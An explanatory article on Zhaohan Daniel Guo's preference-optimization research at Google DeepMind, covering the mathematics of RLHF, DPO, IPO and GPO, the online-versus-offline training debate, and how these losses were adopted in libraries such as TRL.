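# The influence and reception of Zhaohan Daniel Guo's preference-optimization research at Google DeepMind

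## Guo's five papers and the dispute between DPO and RLHF

Zhaohan Daniel Guo is a researcher at Google DeepMind who works on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trying things and receiving rewards. His page in the computer-science bibliography dblp, *Zhaohan Guo*, lists papers going back to 2014, including papers on Agent57, a program that plays Atari games, and BYOL, a method of learning from unlabelled data. Between October 2023 and May 2024 he co-wrote five papers on how to train a language model from people's judgements about which of two answers is better. They appeared during an argument over whether Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a new method that needs less computation, could replace the established method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

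### RLHF in two steps

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. Its developers then fine-tune it on a smaller set of good answers, and preference training usually comes after that. *The Post-Training Frontier* (Sharma, 2026), a Stanford lecture by one of DPO's inventors, still places RLHF at this late stage. RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* describes a newer kind of training alongside it, reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. Preferences matter where no such check exists, and people often find it easier to say which of two summaries is better than to write a good one.

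Researchers treat the model as a *policy* π, a probability distribution over the responses y it might give to a prompt x. The *reference policy*, π_ref, is the model before preference training.

RLHF begins by fitting a reward model. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick one. A second network, usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, then learns to give the winners higher scores than the losers. To get from scores to choices it relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

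$$P(y \text{ beats } y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here r is the score and σ is the sigmoid function. A response wins half the time against one with an equal score, 73% of the time with a one-point lead, and 88% of the time with a two-point lead. Chess Elo ratings work similarly. Fitting the reward model means choosing r to minimise the average of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over the recorded comparisons, where y_w is the winner and y_l the loser. DPO depends on the fact that only the difference between scores matters, so adding five points to every response to a given prompt changes nothing.

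The Bradley-Terry model makes the fairly strong assumption that people's preferences can be described by giving each response a single score. Under this assumption, a population cannot prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Real populations can have such circular preferences, even when each person ranks the options consistently.

The second step trains the policy against the reward model. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, typically one called PPO (proximal policy optimization), makes high-scoring responses more likely. The goal is to maximise

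$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The last term, the KL penalty, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence weighted by τ. The divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses sampled from the policy π. It is zero when π matches the reference policy π_ref and grows as the two move apart. Without the penalty, the policy would drift toward responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the reward scores mean little, or would repeat a single high-scoring answer.

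This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\tau\big)$$

The best policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by τ. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and one scores a point higher, the higher-scoring one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other when τ = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when τ = 0.1. Calculating the exact probabilities requires Z(x), the constant that makes them add up to one. Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could give, which is far too large to compute, so RLHF approaches the solution by trial and error.

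### How DPO does without the reward model

In May 2023 Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, read the formula backwards. If a reward determines an optimal policy, then an optimal policy also reveals the reward behind it. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \tau \log Z(x)$$

The awkward Z(x) depends on the prompt alone and is the same for both responses in a comparison. Since Bradley-Terry uses only the difference of two rewards, it cancels. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss, with the policy under training in place of π*, yields the DPO loss:

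$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\tau \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

DPO treats training as classification on a fixed set of comparisons, and the two language models can directly compute every probability in its loss. Training starts with π equal to π_ref, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2. The loss falls as the ratio of π to π_ref grows for the preferred response compared with the rejected one. Pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order affect the update most, and Rafailov and colleagues reported that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

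Rafailov and colleagues argued for DPO on both mathematical and practical grounds. They proved under mild assumptions that the substitution loses no generality, because for any reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model, some policy expresses an equivalent one. They also described RLHF as "a complex and often unstable procedure" in which developers train several models and sample from one of them throughout training. DPO needed no such sampling and little tuning.

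Their experiments supported this on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In one, GPT-2-large completed film reviews, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. Across 22 training runs, DPO earned more reward than PPO at any given distance from the reference policy, even when PPO had access to the classifier itself. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written references about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human raters who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, the win rate against the reference summaries was 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

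The dialogue test is weaker evidence. It used a PPO-trained model that others had released, and Rafailov and colleagues found no prompt or sampling temperature at which that model beat Pythia-2.8B, a base model without preference training. This failure may reflect the quality of the released model more than that of PPO. They also left open whether a DPO policy generalises to unfamiliar inputs as well as one trained on an explicit reward model, and what happens to DPO when training goes on too long.

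### What nobody yet knew in 2023

DPO clearly made training simpler and more stable, and it required no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) still cited these advantages two years later. It was much less clear what developers gave up by using DPO.

The proof that DPO and RLHF reach the same policy holds if Bradley-Terry fits the data perfectly and both methods find their exact optimum. Neither condition is safe to assume with real people and a limited number of comparisons. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) identified two approximations in RLHF. The first replaces comparisons between responses with a score for each response. The second assumes that the reward model stays accurate on responses unlike those it learned from. They argued that DPO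 avoids the second approximation but still relies on the first. They also suspected that the reward model's imperfect fit to its data had helped keep the policy near the reference, and that DPO loses this benefit.

There was also reason to doubt that sampling new responses during training helped. DPO is an *offline* method that learns from a fixed set of responses, often written by some other model. RLHF is *online* because the policy keeps producing new responses and learning from their scores. The reward model in RLHF learns from the same comparisons that DPO uses, so the sampling adds no new human judgement, although it seems intuitive that a model should learn more from its own attempts.

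These doubts persisted after the original dispute. In September 2026, Zhang (2026) was still examining, in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, why versions of DPO that repeatedly collect new responses outperform the plain offline version. Zhang attributes much of the advantage to the explicit preference model these versions reintroduce, which is similar to the component DPO had removed.

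### The five papers

Guo's papers each take up some part of this. In order of first release:

- October 2023, published at the AISTATS 2024 conference: Azar and colleagues derived RLHF and DPO from one general objective and proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which swaps DPO's logistic loss for a squared loss with a finite target.
- December 2023, ICML 2024: Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replaced the reward model with a preference model that reads both responses together, and made the goal of training a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats. The method goes by the initials NLHF.
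- February 2024, ICML 2024: Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, showed that DPO, IPO and an earlier loss called SLiC belong to one family (GPO), with a member for each suitable convex function.
- March 2024, ICML 2024: Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, proved that IPO, when it trains on the policy's own responses, heads for the same kind of equilibrium as NLHF.
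- May 2024, a preprint: Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared the two ways of training on four open datasets, found online training generally ahead, and tested several explanations.

Guo also co-authored a sixth alignment paper, *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (May 2024). Rafael Rafailov, DPO's first author, is also a co-author, so the two sides of this dispute were at least willing to work together.

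### What the record shows of Guo's part

The five papers have between seven and 18 authors each, and Guo is not the first author of any. Four people appear on all five papers, namely Guo, Daniele Calandriello, Rémi Munos and Michal Valko. Anyone who treats the papers as a single body of work could just as fairly credit it to any of the other three as to Guo.

Author order is a poor guide to who did what. Guo is listed fourth of seven on the IPO paper itself but second in dblp's entry for it, and he is second of ten on the GPO paper. Neither paper has a note on contributions. Equal-contribution marks are a little more informative. On the NLHF paper, nine of the 18 authors have one, including Guo. On the online IPO paper, only Calandriello and Guo have one, out of 13 authors, which is the best documentary evidence for his having a leading role in any of the five papers.

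Only the May 2024 study includes a written statement of who did what. According to this statement, Yunhao Tang started the project, ran experiments and wrote the draft, and Zeyu Zheng made the observations that prompted it. Guo developed the hypotheses with Tang as results came in, analysed the key experiments with Tang and Zheng, and helped to structure the presentation. The statement uses first names; "Daniel" is Guo, and "Daniele" is Calandriello, who helped to build the code. Guo appears to have given no public talks or interviews and written no posts about this research, so the papers are the only source for his views.

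His surname causes a further mix-up. Papers on online training often cite "Guo et al., 2024" for a method called online AI feedback, in which a language model replaces a person in judging pairs of fresh responses. That Guo is Shangmin Guo, a different researcher, whom a March 2024 guide to preference training by Guo and Xiong (2024) lists at the University of Edinburgh. The two are easy to confuse because the subject is nearly the same, the year is the same, and Bilal Piot, who co-wrote four of the five papers above, also co-wrote the online AI feedback paper.

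### What counts as influence

The strongest evidence of a paper's influence is later work that builds on its method, such as a study that adopts the IPO loss or the Nash objective, changes something and reports the result. Shangmin Guo's online AI feedback is a modest example. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), its algorithm can in principle use the DPO, IPO or SLiC loss equally well, so IPO is one of several interchangeable options.

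Code that implements a method is another kind of evidence. When the maintainers of TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models after pretraining, include a loss, people can use it without reading the derivation. Its inclusion is not evidence of how many people use it, or of whether it works better for them than the default.

Citation alone is the weakest evidence of influence. *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (2024) cites the IPO paper, the NLHF paper and the May 2024 study within a few entries of one another, but a reader can't tell from the reference list which of them, if any, changed what its authors did.

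## Preference losses that do not assume a reward score: IPO and GPO

Azar and colleagues based their criticism of DPO on how developers collect preference data. For most pairs of responses, one person compares them once. If 80% of people would prefer A to B, a single label still records only that A won, and a method that fits the labels directly treats the preference as 100%. DPO's loss then has no minimum. It keeps falling as the gap between the two responses widens, so the best policy never produces B. The KL penalty is meant to prevent this, but its strength τ makes no difference at the optimum.

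### Why the log-odds cause trouble

To locate the fault, Azar and colleagues wrote down a general objective, which they called ΨPO:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y \text{ beats } y' \mid x)\big)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here μ is the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset, p is the true share of people who prefer y to y', and Ψ is any function that never decreases. Ψ determines how much each increase in p counts in the objective. If Ψ(q) = log(q/(1−q)), the log-odds, and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the objective has the same solution as RLHF and DPO, because the log-odds of a Bradley-Terry preference equal the difference between the two responses' reward scores.

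Small increases in a response's win rate near 100% raise the log-odds more than much larger increases near 50%. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41, while going from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. At 100% the log-odds are infinite, so no finite penalty can offset them.

### The IPO loss

IPO takes Ψ to be the identity, so the value of a win rate is the win rate itself. Because this value can't exceed 1, the penalty always affects the solution. The exact solution multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(w(y)/τ), where w(y) is its average win rate against responses from μ.

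Both IPO and DPO can be written in terms of one quantity, the log-ratio gap:

$$\rho = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

It measures how far training has moved the winner up relative to the loser. At IPO's solution the gap between any two responses equals the difference in their average win rates, divided by τ. A dataset doesn't contain average win rates, but Azar and colleagues proved that single labels can stand in for them when the two responses in each pair are independent draws from μ. Each comparison then enters the regression twice, with a target of 1/τ when read as a win and 0 when read the other way round. Adding the two squared errors gives a single target halfway between:

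$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\left(\rho - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

Suppose there are only two responses, A always beats B, and both μ and the reference policy choose each response half the time. DPO's optimal policy always chooses A, for every τ. A's average win rate is 3/4, since half of its opponents are also A, and B's is 1/4. IPO therefore gives A a probability of σ(0.5/τ), which is 0.51 at τ = 10, 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.99 at τ = 0.1.

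The paper's experiments were small. One used three comparisons among three responses (A beats B, B beats C, A beats C), and its policy was a vector of three numbers. DPO converged on A at every τ, while IPO stayed nearer the uniform reference as τ grew. Azar and colleagues also found that DPO drives a response with no recorded win to probability zero. They expected this to be much more common in real data, where many responses appear only once.

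A four-response example with partly circular preferences is less convincing. Azar and colleagues report that at τ = 0.1 IPO favoured the fourth response, which beats each of the others 75% of the time. DPO favoured the first, which beats the second 99% of the time but usually loses to the other two. But if all pairs are equally common, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by average win rate, and the fourth has a higher average than the first (69% against 50%). DPO's exact optimum should therefore also favour the fourth, so the difference probably comes from how they sampled the data or ran the training.

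No language model appears in any of these tests. Azar and colleagues left that to future work.

### Noisy labels, early stopping and generalisation

Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, answered with a one-page note. According to Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives* (2024), he defended DPO and proposed changes to address the weak regularisation. His remedy, label smoothing, is now called conservative DPO, or cDPO. It assumes that each label is wrong with probability ε and gives the reversed comparison a weight of ε in the loss.

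Smoothing also gives DPO a finite target. The logistic loss is lowest when the policy's implied preference, σ(τρ), equals the probability that the label is right. With ε = 10%, σ(τρ) = 0.9, so ρ = (log 9)/τ, or about 2.2/τ. More generally, *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that the optimal value of τρ is log(η/(1−η)), where η is the probability that the response wins. This value is infinite only if η is exactly 0 or 1. In the two-response example, smoothed DPO gives A a probability of 0.90 at τ = 1, and smoothing of about 38% would reproduce IPO's 0.62. Both IPO and smoothed DPO can therefore keep the policy near the reference, but they differ in how strongly they hold it back and in how they treat a pair that overshoots its target.

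Another reply is that nobody trains to the optimum. DPO's gradient shrinks as the gap grows, with the slope of the logistic loss falling from 0.5 at the start to 0.007 once τρ reaches 5. The three-response experiment ran for 18,000 steps with nine comparisons per step, so the policy was trained on each comparison about 54,000 times. Language models usually make only a few passes over their preference data. Azar and colleagues accepted that early stopping can limit overfitting. With early stopping, however, the learning rate and the number of steps determine how far the policy drifts, which τ was supposed to control. Later theory has moved toward this setting. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, by Im and Li, analyses a finite number of training steps instead of assuming convergence, and its results cover DPO, IPO and SLiC.

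The toy policies also had a separate parameter for each response, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt. If 80% of people like a certain style of answer, about a fifth of the labels on similar prompts will go against it. A model that can't memorise individual pairs will learn a preference rate close to 80%, even if nobody labelled any pair twice. A large model that sees the same pairs many times can memorise them, and then the original argument applies.

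Another option is to put back the reward model, whose imperfect fit may have helped to restrain RLHF. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a method that trains the policy to match an explicit reward model on offline responses. If the responses are diverse enough, this is equivalent to RLHF, but the policy then inherits any errors in the reward model.

### GPO and the choice of loss

Six of the seven IPO authors, Guo among them, also worked on the GPO paper. Tang and colleagues start from the observation that predicting the winner of a comparison is ordinary yes-or-no classification, for which statisticians have devised many losses. Any of these can train a reward model. Replacing the reward difference with the policy's log-ratio gap turns it into a preference loss:

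$$\mathcal{L}_f(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[f(\tau\rho)\big]$$

The function f should be convex and slope downward at zero, so that training starts by raising the winner's probability relative to the loser's. Tang and colleagues proved that the policy with the lowest loss is the one RLHF would reach with a reward model trained with the same f. They write β for τ, as most software does.

| Classification loss | f(z), where z = τρ | What happens as z grows | Preference method |
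|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−z)) | keeps falling, ever more slowly | DPO |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | keeps falling, ever more slowly | new in GPO |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^z)² | keeps falling, ever more slowly | new in GPO |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | flat from z = 1 | SLiC |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − z)² | flat from z = 1 | new in GPO |
| Squared | (z − 1)² | rises after z = 1 | IPO |

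The Savage loss is not convex for z below about −0.7, although the GPO paper lists it with the convex losses. The squared loss in the table has a target gap of 1/τ, twice the target in the IPO paper, so τ = 1 in the table corresponds to τ = 0.5 in that paper.

The right-hand tail of f determines what happens to a pair the policy already ranks correctly. Under the logistic loss, the winner keeps gaining slowly. Once z passes 1, the hinge loss has no further effect on the pair, while the squared loss pushes z back down. When Tang and colleagues reran the three-response example, the losses with a slow tail pushed the policy toward certainty and the others did not. This supports the original diagnosis of DPO, but it also means IPO's squared loss is only one of several fixes.

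The losses are more alike near the reference policy, where the gaps are small and any smooth f behaves like a squared loss with regularisation strength τ multiplied by |f''(0)/f'(0)|. That ratio is 1 for the squared loss and 0.5 for the logistic loss, so DPO needs about twice the τ for equally strong regularisation at the start of training. Farther from the reference policy, the tails of the losses make the difference larger.

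Tang and colleagues tested the six losses on summarisation. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the true judge, tried values of τ from 0.01 to 100, and evaluated each policy every 2,000 steps up to 20,000. As the policies moved away from their starting point, their win rates rose and later fell. The peak win rate was about the same for every loss and came at a similar KL divergence. The squared and truncated quadratic losses reached it with τ around 1, and the others with τ around 10. In a separate evaluation, the language model PaLM 2 compared 2,000 summaries with those of the reference policy. The losses again performed about equally well at their best settings, so choosing τ well mattered more than choosing f.

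This weakens the practical case for IPO, and for any other single loss. Tang and colleagues remark that real preferences are almost never certain, and that DPO and similar slow-tailed losses behave reasonably well under that uncertainty. The evidence comes from one task with models as judges, so it doesn't rule out differences between losses in other settings. But it suggests that comparing two losses at the same τ mostly means comparing two regularisation strengths.

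### IPO still gives each response one number

IPO avoids the Bradley-Terry assumption but still ranks responses by a single number, their average win rate against μ. That number exists for any pattern of preferences. Its weakness is that it depends on which responses are in the dataset.

In a circular case, A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A. If all three are equally common in the data, each has an average win rate of 50%, and IPO leaves the reference policy unchanged. If people's preferences stay the same but A makes up half the data and B and C a quarter each, C's average rises to 62.5% because it beats A, which is now the most common. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, IPO would then give C a probability of 73%. Tang and colleagues acknowledged that GPO has this kind of difficulty with complex preferences, and pointed to Nash equilibria as a possible solution.

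Wills and colleagues have since analyzed the error that relying on a single score introduces into DPO. Score differences around any three responses must add up to zero, and the researchers measure how far real preferences depart from this with a quantity they call triangle-curl. Even preferences that aren't circular can break the rule. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, Bradley-Terry requires A to beat C 98.8% of the time, so a true figure of 90% violates it. A larger model can't remove the resulting error. The analysis assumes that no preference is completely certain, so it addresses the Bradley-Terry assumption but not the overfitting argument.

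### Loss options in open-source libraries

Hugging Face quickly added IPO to its TRL library, in version 0.7.5, together with label smoothing, according to the release notes *IPO & KTO & cDPO loss*. In August 2026 the *DPO Trainer* documentation still listed "ipo" among about 15 loss types, with DPO's logistic loss as the default.

Other training libraries followed TRL. PyTorch offered both the IPO and hinge losses in version 0.2 of its fine-tuning library, torchtune, and later gave IPO its own class. Cerebras, which makes AI chips, includes the two losses in code based on TRL's, and the training library EasyDeL lists them too. In April 2026, the contributor BrownianNotion noted that IPO was the only alternative to the logistic loss that users could select in Axolotl's DPO trainer, and proposed making the rest of TRL's losses available. IPO is thus a standard option in 2026, though several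 of these libraries took it from TRL.

GPO has had much less visible influence than IPO. TRL's list of losses includes none of the three new ones in the GPO paper, and Hugging Face credits the hinge loss to earlier work. The list does include DiscoPOP, which came from a project that used language models to search for better preference losses. Hugging Face describes DiscoPOP as a "log-ratio modulated loss", which suggests that it works on the same log-ratio gap as GPO, but that resemblance alone doesn't establish that the search started from GPO.

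TRL's version of IPO also differs from the published one. A language model's probability for a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. DPO uses this sum. In its 2024 documentation, Hugging Face states that the IPO loss instead averages over the tokens "as per the paper", but the published derivation uses the probability of the whole response, without averaging. The release notes for the earlier version 0.7.11, *DPO important fixes*, mention fixed "issues with respect to IPO loss" without explaining them. A switch from summing to averaging would fit this description but is unconfirmed. In 2026 Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* for a related trainer still specifies length-normalised probabilities for IPO.

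When the loss averages over tokens, it divides by two different response lengths, so the constant Z(x) no longer cancels and the exact solution and the meaning of τ are lost. The target also grows. At τ = 0.1, the target in the published loss is a total gap of 5. In the averaged loss it is 5 per token, which is a total gap of 1,000 for two responses of 200 tokens each. Training is unlikely to get anywhere near that, so the target probably won't limit how far the policy moves from the reference model.

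### Benchmark comparisons with DPO

For its own comparison, Hugging Face trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Zephyr and OpenHermes, with DPO, IPO and a third method, KTO, at ten values of τ between 0.01 and 0.9, according to *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*. It scored the models on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions whose answers are graded by a language model. Argilla reports that IPO did well on Zephyr but not on OpenHermes, and calls the outcome inconclusive. Given the GPO results, Hugging Face was right to try many values of τ. However, if the runs used averaged probabilities, they tested TRL's variant and provide little evidence about the loss that Azar and colleagues derived.

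Informal evidence is more favorable to IPO. The blogger Nguyen (2025), who at first found the method ad hoc and noticed the lack of language-model experiments, writes that it works well in his own experience and in other papers. None of this evidence shows a consistent advantage over a well-tuned DPO.

### Responses that the data leave out

Azar and colleagues proved that the IPO loss has a single minimum, provided that μ can produce exactly the same responses as the reference policy. Their appendix shows why the condition matters, using a case in which the reference policy chooses equally among three responses but the dataset compares only the first two. Minimizing the loss then fixes the ratio between those two probabilities but does not constrain the third. If the first response always wins and τ = 1, the ratio is 1.65. Probabilities of 62%, 38% and 0% satisfy it, and so do 0.6%, 0.4%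 and 99%. The loss is equally low for both policies, although the second nearly always gives an answer that nobody has rated. DPO has the same problem, since its loss depends on the same ratio.

For a language model, the condition fails in practice. The reference policy gives some probability to almost any string of text, and a preference dataset contains only a tiny fraction of these strings. A jump to 99% is unlikely because training begins at the reference policy and the shared parameters tend to move the probabilities of similar responses together, but the loss itself does not prevent it.

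Tang and colleagues described the same gap in terms of the KL penalty. Near the reference policy, an offline loss penalises the square of the policy's departure from it, averaged over responses in the dataset. The gradient of the true KL penalty has the same form, but the average is over responses from the current policy. In their summarisation runs, the two penalties rose together when τ was large but diverged when a small τ let the policy move far from the reference. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, accordingly treat the source of the responses as a design choice separate from the loss. Calandriello and colleagues kept the IPO loss but trained on pairs that the current policy had just written.

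## Whether a model must learn from its own responses: online and offline training

Training a policy on its own new responses takes more computation than training it on a fixed set, because the policy has to keep generating text and a reward model has to score each new pair. The extra computation is easy to justify in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a game-playing program, for example, gets its true score whenever it tries a new move. In RLHF, however, the reward model is trained on the same human comparisons that an offline method uses directly, so if a shortage of human judgement limits both methods, online training shouldn't have much of an advantage.

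Tang and colleagues raised this argument themselves in May 2024. They then reported that online training did have an advantage, and tried to work out why.

### The comparison on four datasets

Tang and colleagues used four public datasets: OpenAI's summarisation dataset, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, and side-by-side comparisons from Chat Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers. Human raters could not judge every new policy, so the researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on the human labels to use in place of the raters. They then used this model to relabel the training pairs.

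The offline arm applied the IPO loss directly to the relabelled pairs. The online arm first trained a smaller preference model on those pairs. The policy then generated two responses to each prompt, the smaller model labelled one as preferred, and the same IPO loss updated the policy. Both arms started from the same fine-tuned policy. The policies and the smaller preference model each had 770 million parameters and used Google's T5X framework.

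The golden model also judged the final results, comparing each policy's responses with those of a fixed, strong opponent that had trained online against the golden model. Tang and colleagues plotted the win rate against the KL divergence from the starting policy. With both online and offline training, the win rate rose and then fell as the policies began to exploit errors in their training signal. At a given KL divergence, the online policies generally had higher win rates, and their peaks were higher on all four datasets. The gap was larger on summarisation and helpfulness than on the other two.

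Tuning mostly favoured the offline arm, which pooled runs with three learning rates, three values of τ and two training lengths, while the online arm used one configuration. However, that configuration had been tuned extensively for summarisation in earlier papers, so the online arm was at little disadvantage on that dataset.

### Five explanations and their tests

One possible explanation was that online training has better coverage, because the policy keeps changing and so may see a wider range of responses. Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, about 128,000, with the labels. Offline training on these pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly, as expected. When they shuffled the pairs, offline training did little better than on the original dataset, even though the prompts, responses and labels were unchanged. Light shuffling did no harm,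 so the policy apparently needs to see responses at roughly the stage when it would have written them. On Chat Arena, however, offline training on the shuffled data came close to the online result.

Another possibility was that the offline responses were poor. To test this, Tang and colleagues had the final online policies generate both responses in every pair and had the golden model label them. Offline training on these much better responses improved the policy only slightly, and its win rate stayed low.

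They argue that the theory behind IPO and DPO fails to predict this result. On their reading, IPO's solution should improve on the policy that wrote the data, yet here it fell far short. They suspect the theory fails because it assumes that the data cover every possible response, when a trained policy writes only a narrow range of them. But the theory guarantees less than they suggest. IPO maximises the win rate against the data-writing policy minus a penalty, which is τ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. If τ is 0.1 and the data-writing policy's divergence is 3 higher than the solution's, the theory guarantees the solution a win rate of only 20% against that policy, not 50%. The penalty may therefore explain part of the shortfall, but it can't easily explain all of it, because win rates barely improved even as the policies moved away from the reference.

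The next test used policies as classifiers, treating a policy as preferring whichever response had gained more log-probability relative to the reference policy. Preference models classified more accurately, reaching 70–90% on their training data, while offline policies of the same size peaked at about 70%. On the fixed dataset, offline policies reached 60–70% accuracy, while online policies stayed slightly below 50% but wrote better responses. Among the offline results, accuracy and win rate had little correlation.

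The offline policies also became better classifiers in an unexpected way. During training, the probability of the dataset's preferred responses fell, and the probability of the rejected ones fell further. This widens the gap that the loss measures, but the lost probability has to go to responses outside the dataset. The probability of preferred responses also fell in the online runs, but by a smaller amount.

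The classification test compares a policy's accuracy with the quality of its own writing, so it doesn't show whether online training benefits from a separate, more accurate preference model.

To test whether contrastive losses caused the gap between online and offline training, Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with a "best-of-2" loss, which fine-tunes the policy on the winner of each pair and ignores the loser. Online training still did better on two of the three datasets. On Chat Arena, offline training matched online training and did slightly better at high KL divergence. With this loss, training on the shuffled data also worked about as well as online training, so coverage does seem to explain the gap here.

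Finally, they tried policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters with the same preference model. On two of three datasets, larger policies trained on shuffled data came much closer to the online result. Ordinary offline training caught up more slowly, and the results don't show whether it would ever match online training. The evidence against coverage therefore comes mainly from small policies trained with a contrastive loss.

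### Data close to the starting policy

Tang and colleagues then varied which policies wrote the offline pairs: the starting policy, an online policy after 800 steps, or one after 4,000. Pairing responses from the 800-step and 4,000-step policies gave a strong contrast in quality, but this did not help by itself. Results improved when the starting policy wrote at least one response in each pair. The original dataset was also hard to beat, probably because the starting policy had been fine-tuned on its responses and so wrote similar ones. They suggest that such data at least get the first training step right, much as the beginning of an online run would.

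This is useful advice for anyone collecting preference data, but it is narrower than the paper's claim that its findings imply "the fundamental necessity of on-policy learning for AI alignment". The study measured budget by KL divergence, but developers pay for computing time, and online training uses more of it. The policies were small even for 2024. A model simulated the human judges, and the evaluation prompts came from the training data, so the study gives little evidence about new prompts or real people. Tang and colleagues deny that offline methods must perform worse, and they point out that an offline method is effectively online if its dataset is refreshed often enough.

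### Responses the starting policy rarely writes

A month earlier, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, had asked when fresh samples help. In one set of experiments, they rewarded a language model based on the length of its responses and varied how out of date its training samples were. Fresher samples gave better results when the reward favoured the shortest possible responses, which the reference policy rarely wrote, but made almost no difference when it favoured responses of average length. This could explain why Chat Arena behaved differently, if its best responses are ones the starting policy already tends to write, but Tang and colleagues did not test that.

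Offline losses also constrain a model least when it moves toward unlikely responses. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, proved that every policy PPO can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach every policy that minimises the DPO loss. In their counterexample, which resembles the one in the IPO paper's appendix, DPO can give 90% of the probability to a response missing from the data. In a small simulation, DPO raised the probability of one such response from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO also beat DPO in all their dialogue and coding experiments, but these are weaker evidence about sampling because the two algorithms differ in other ways too.

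Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) made the argument more precise in *The Importance of Online Data*. They measure coverage by the largest value that π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) can take. DPO and IPO are guaranteed to find the best policy only if this ratio is bounded for every possible policy, including one that always gives the response least likely under the reference policy. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and responses of ten tokens, there are 10²⁰ possible responses, so the bound must be at least 10²⁰. Online RLHF needs a bound only for policies within some KL divergence of the reference, because it can measure the KL penalty on the policy's own responses and so keep the policy in that region.

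The shuffling test is consistent with this. It changed which responses were in the data, but the offline policy still had no penalty measured on its own output. Song and colleagues add one in their method, HyPO, which applies the DPO loss to the offline pairs and estimates the KL penalty from fresh responses, which need no labels. On summaries of Reddit posts, HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO and stayed closer to the reference policy.

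### Judging may be easier than writing

A better KL penalty doesn't seem to be enough to close the gap between offline and online training. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) compared offline and online DPO with identical settings, including the regularisation, and GPT-4o still preferred the online model's summaries. The offline model trained on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The online model wrote 25 summaries per prompt, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked them, and DPO then trained the online model on the best and worst.

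Swamy and colleagues object that Tang and colleagues never identified how on-policy samples help, since the samples add no new human judgement. Swamy and colleagues also prove that RLHF and DPO produce the same policy if reward models and policies can express the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum.

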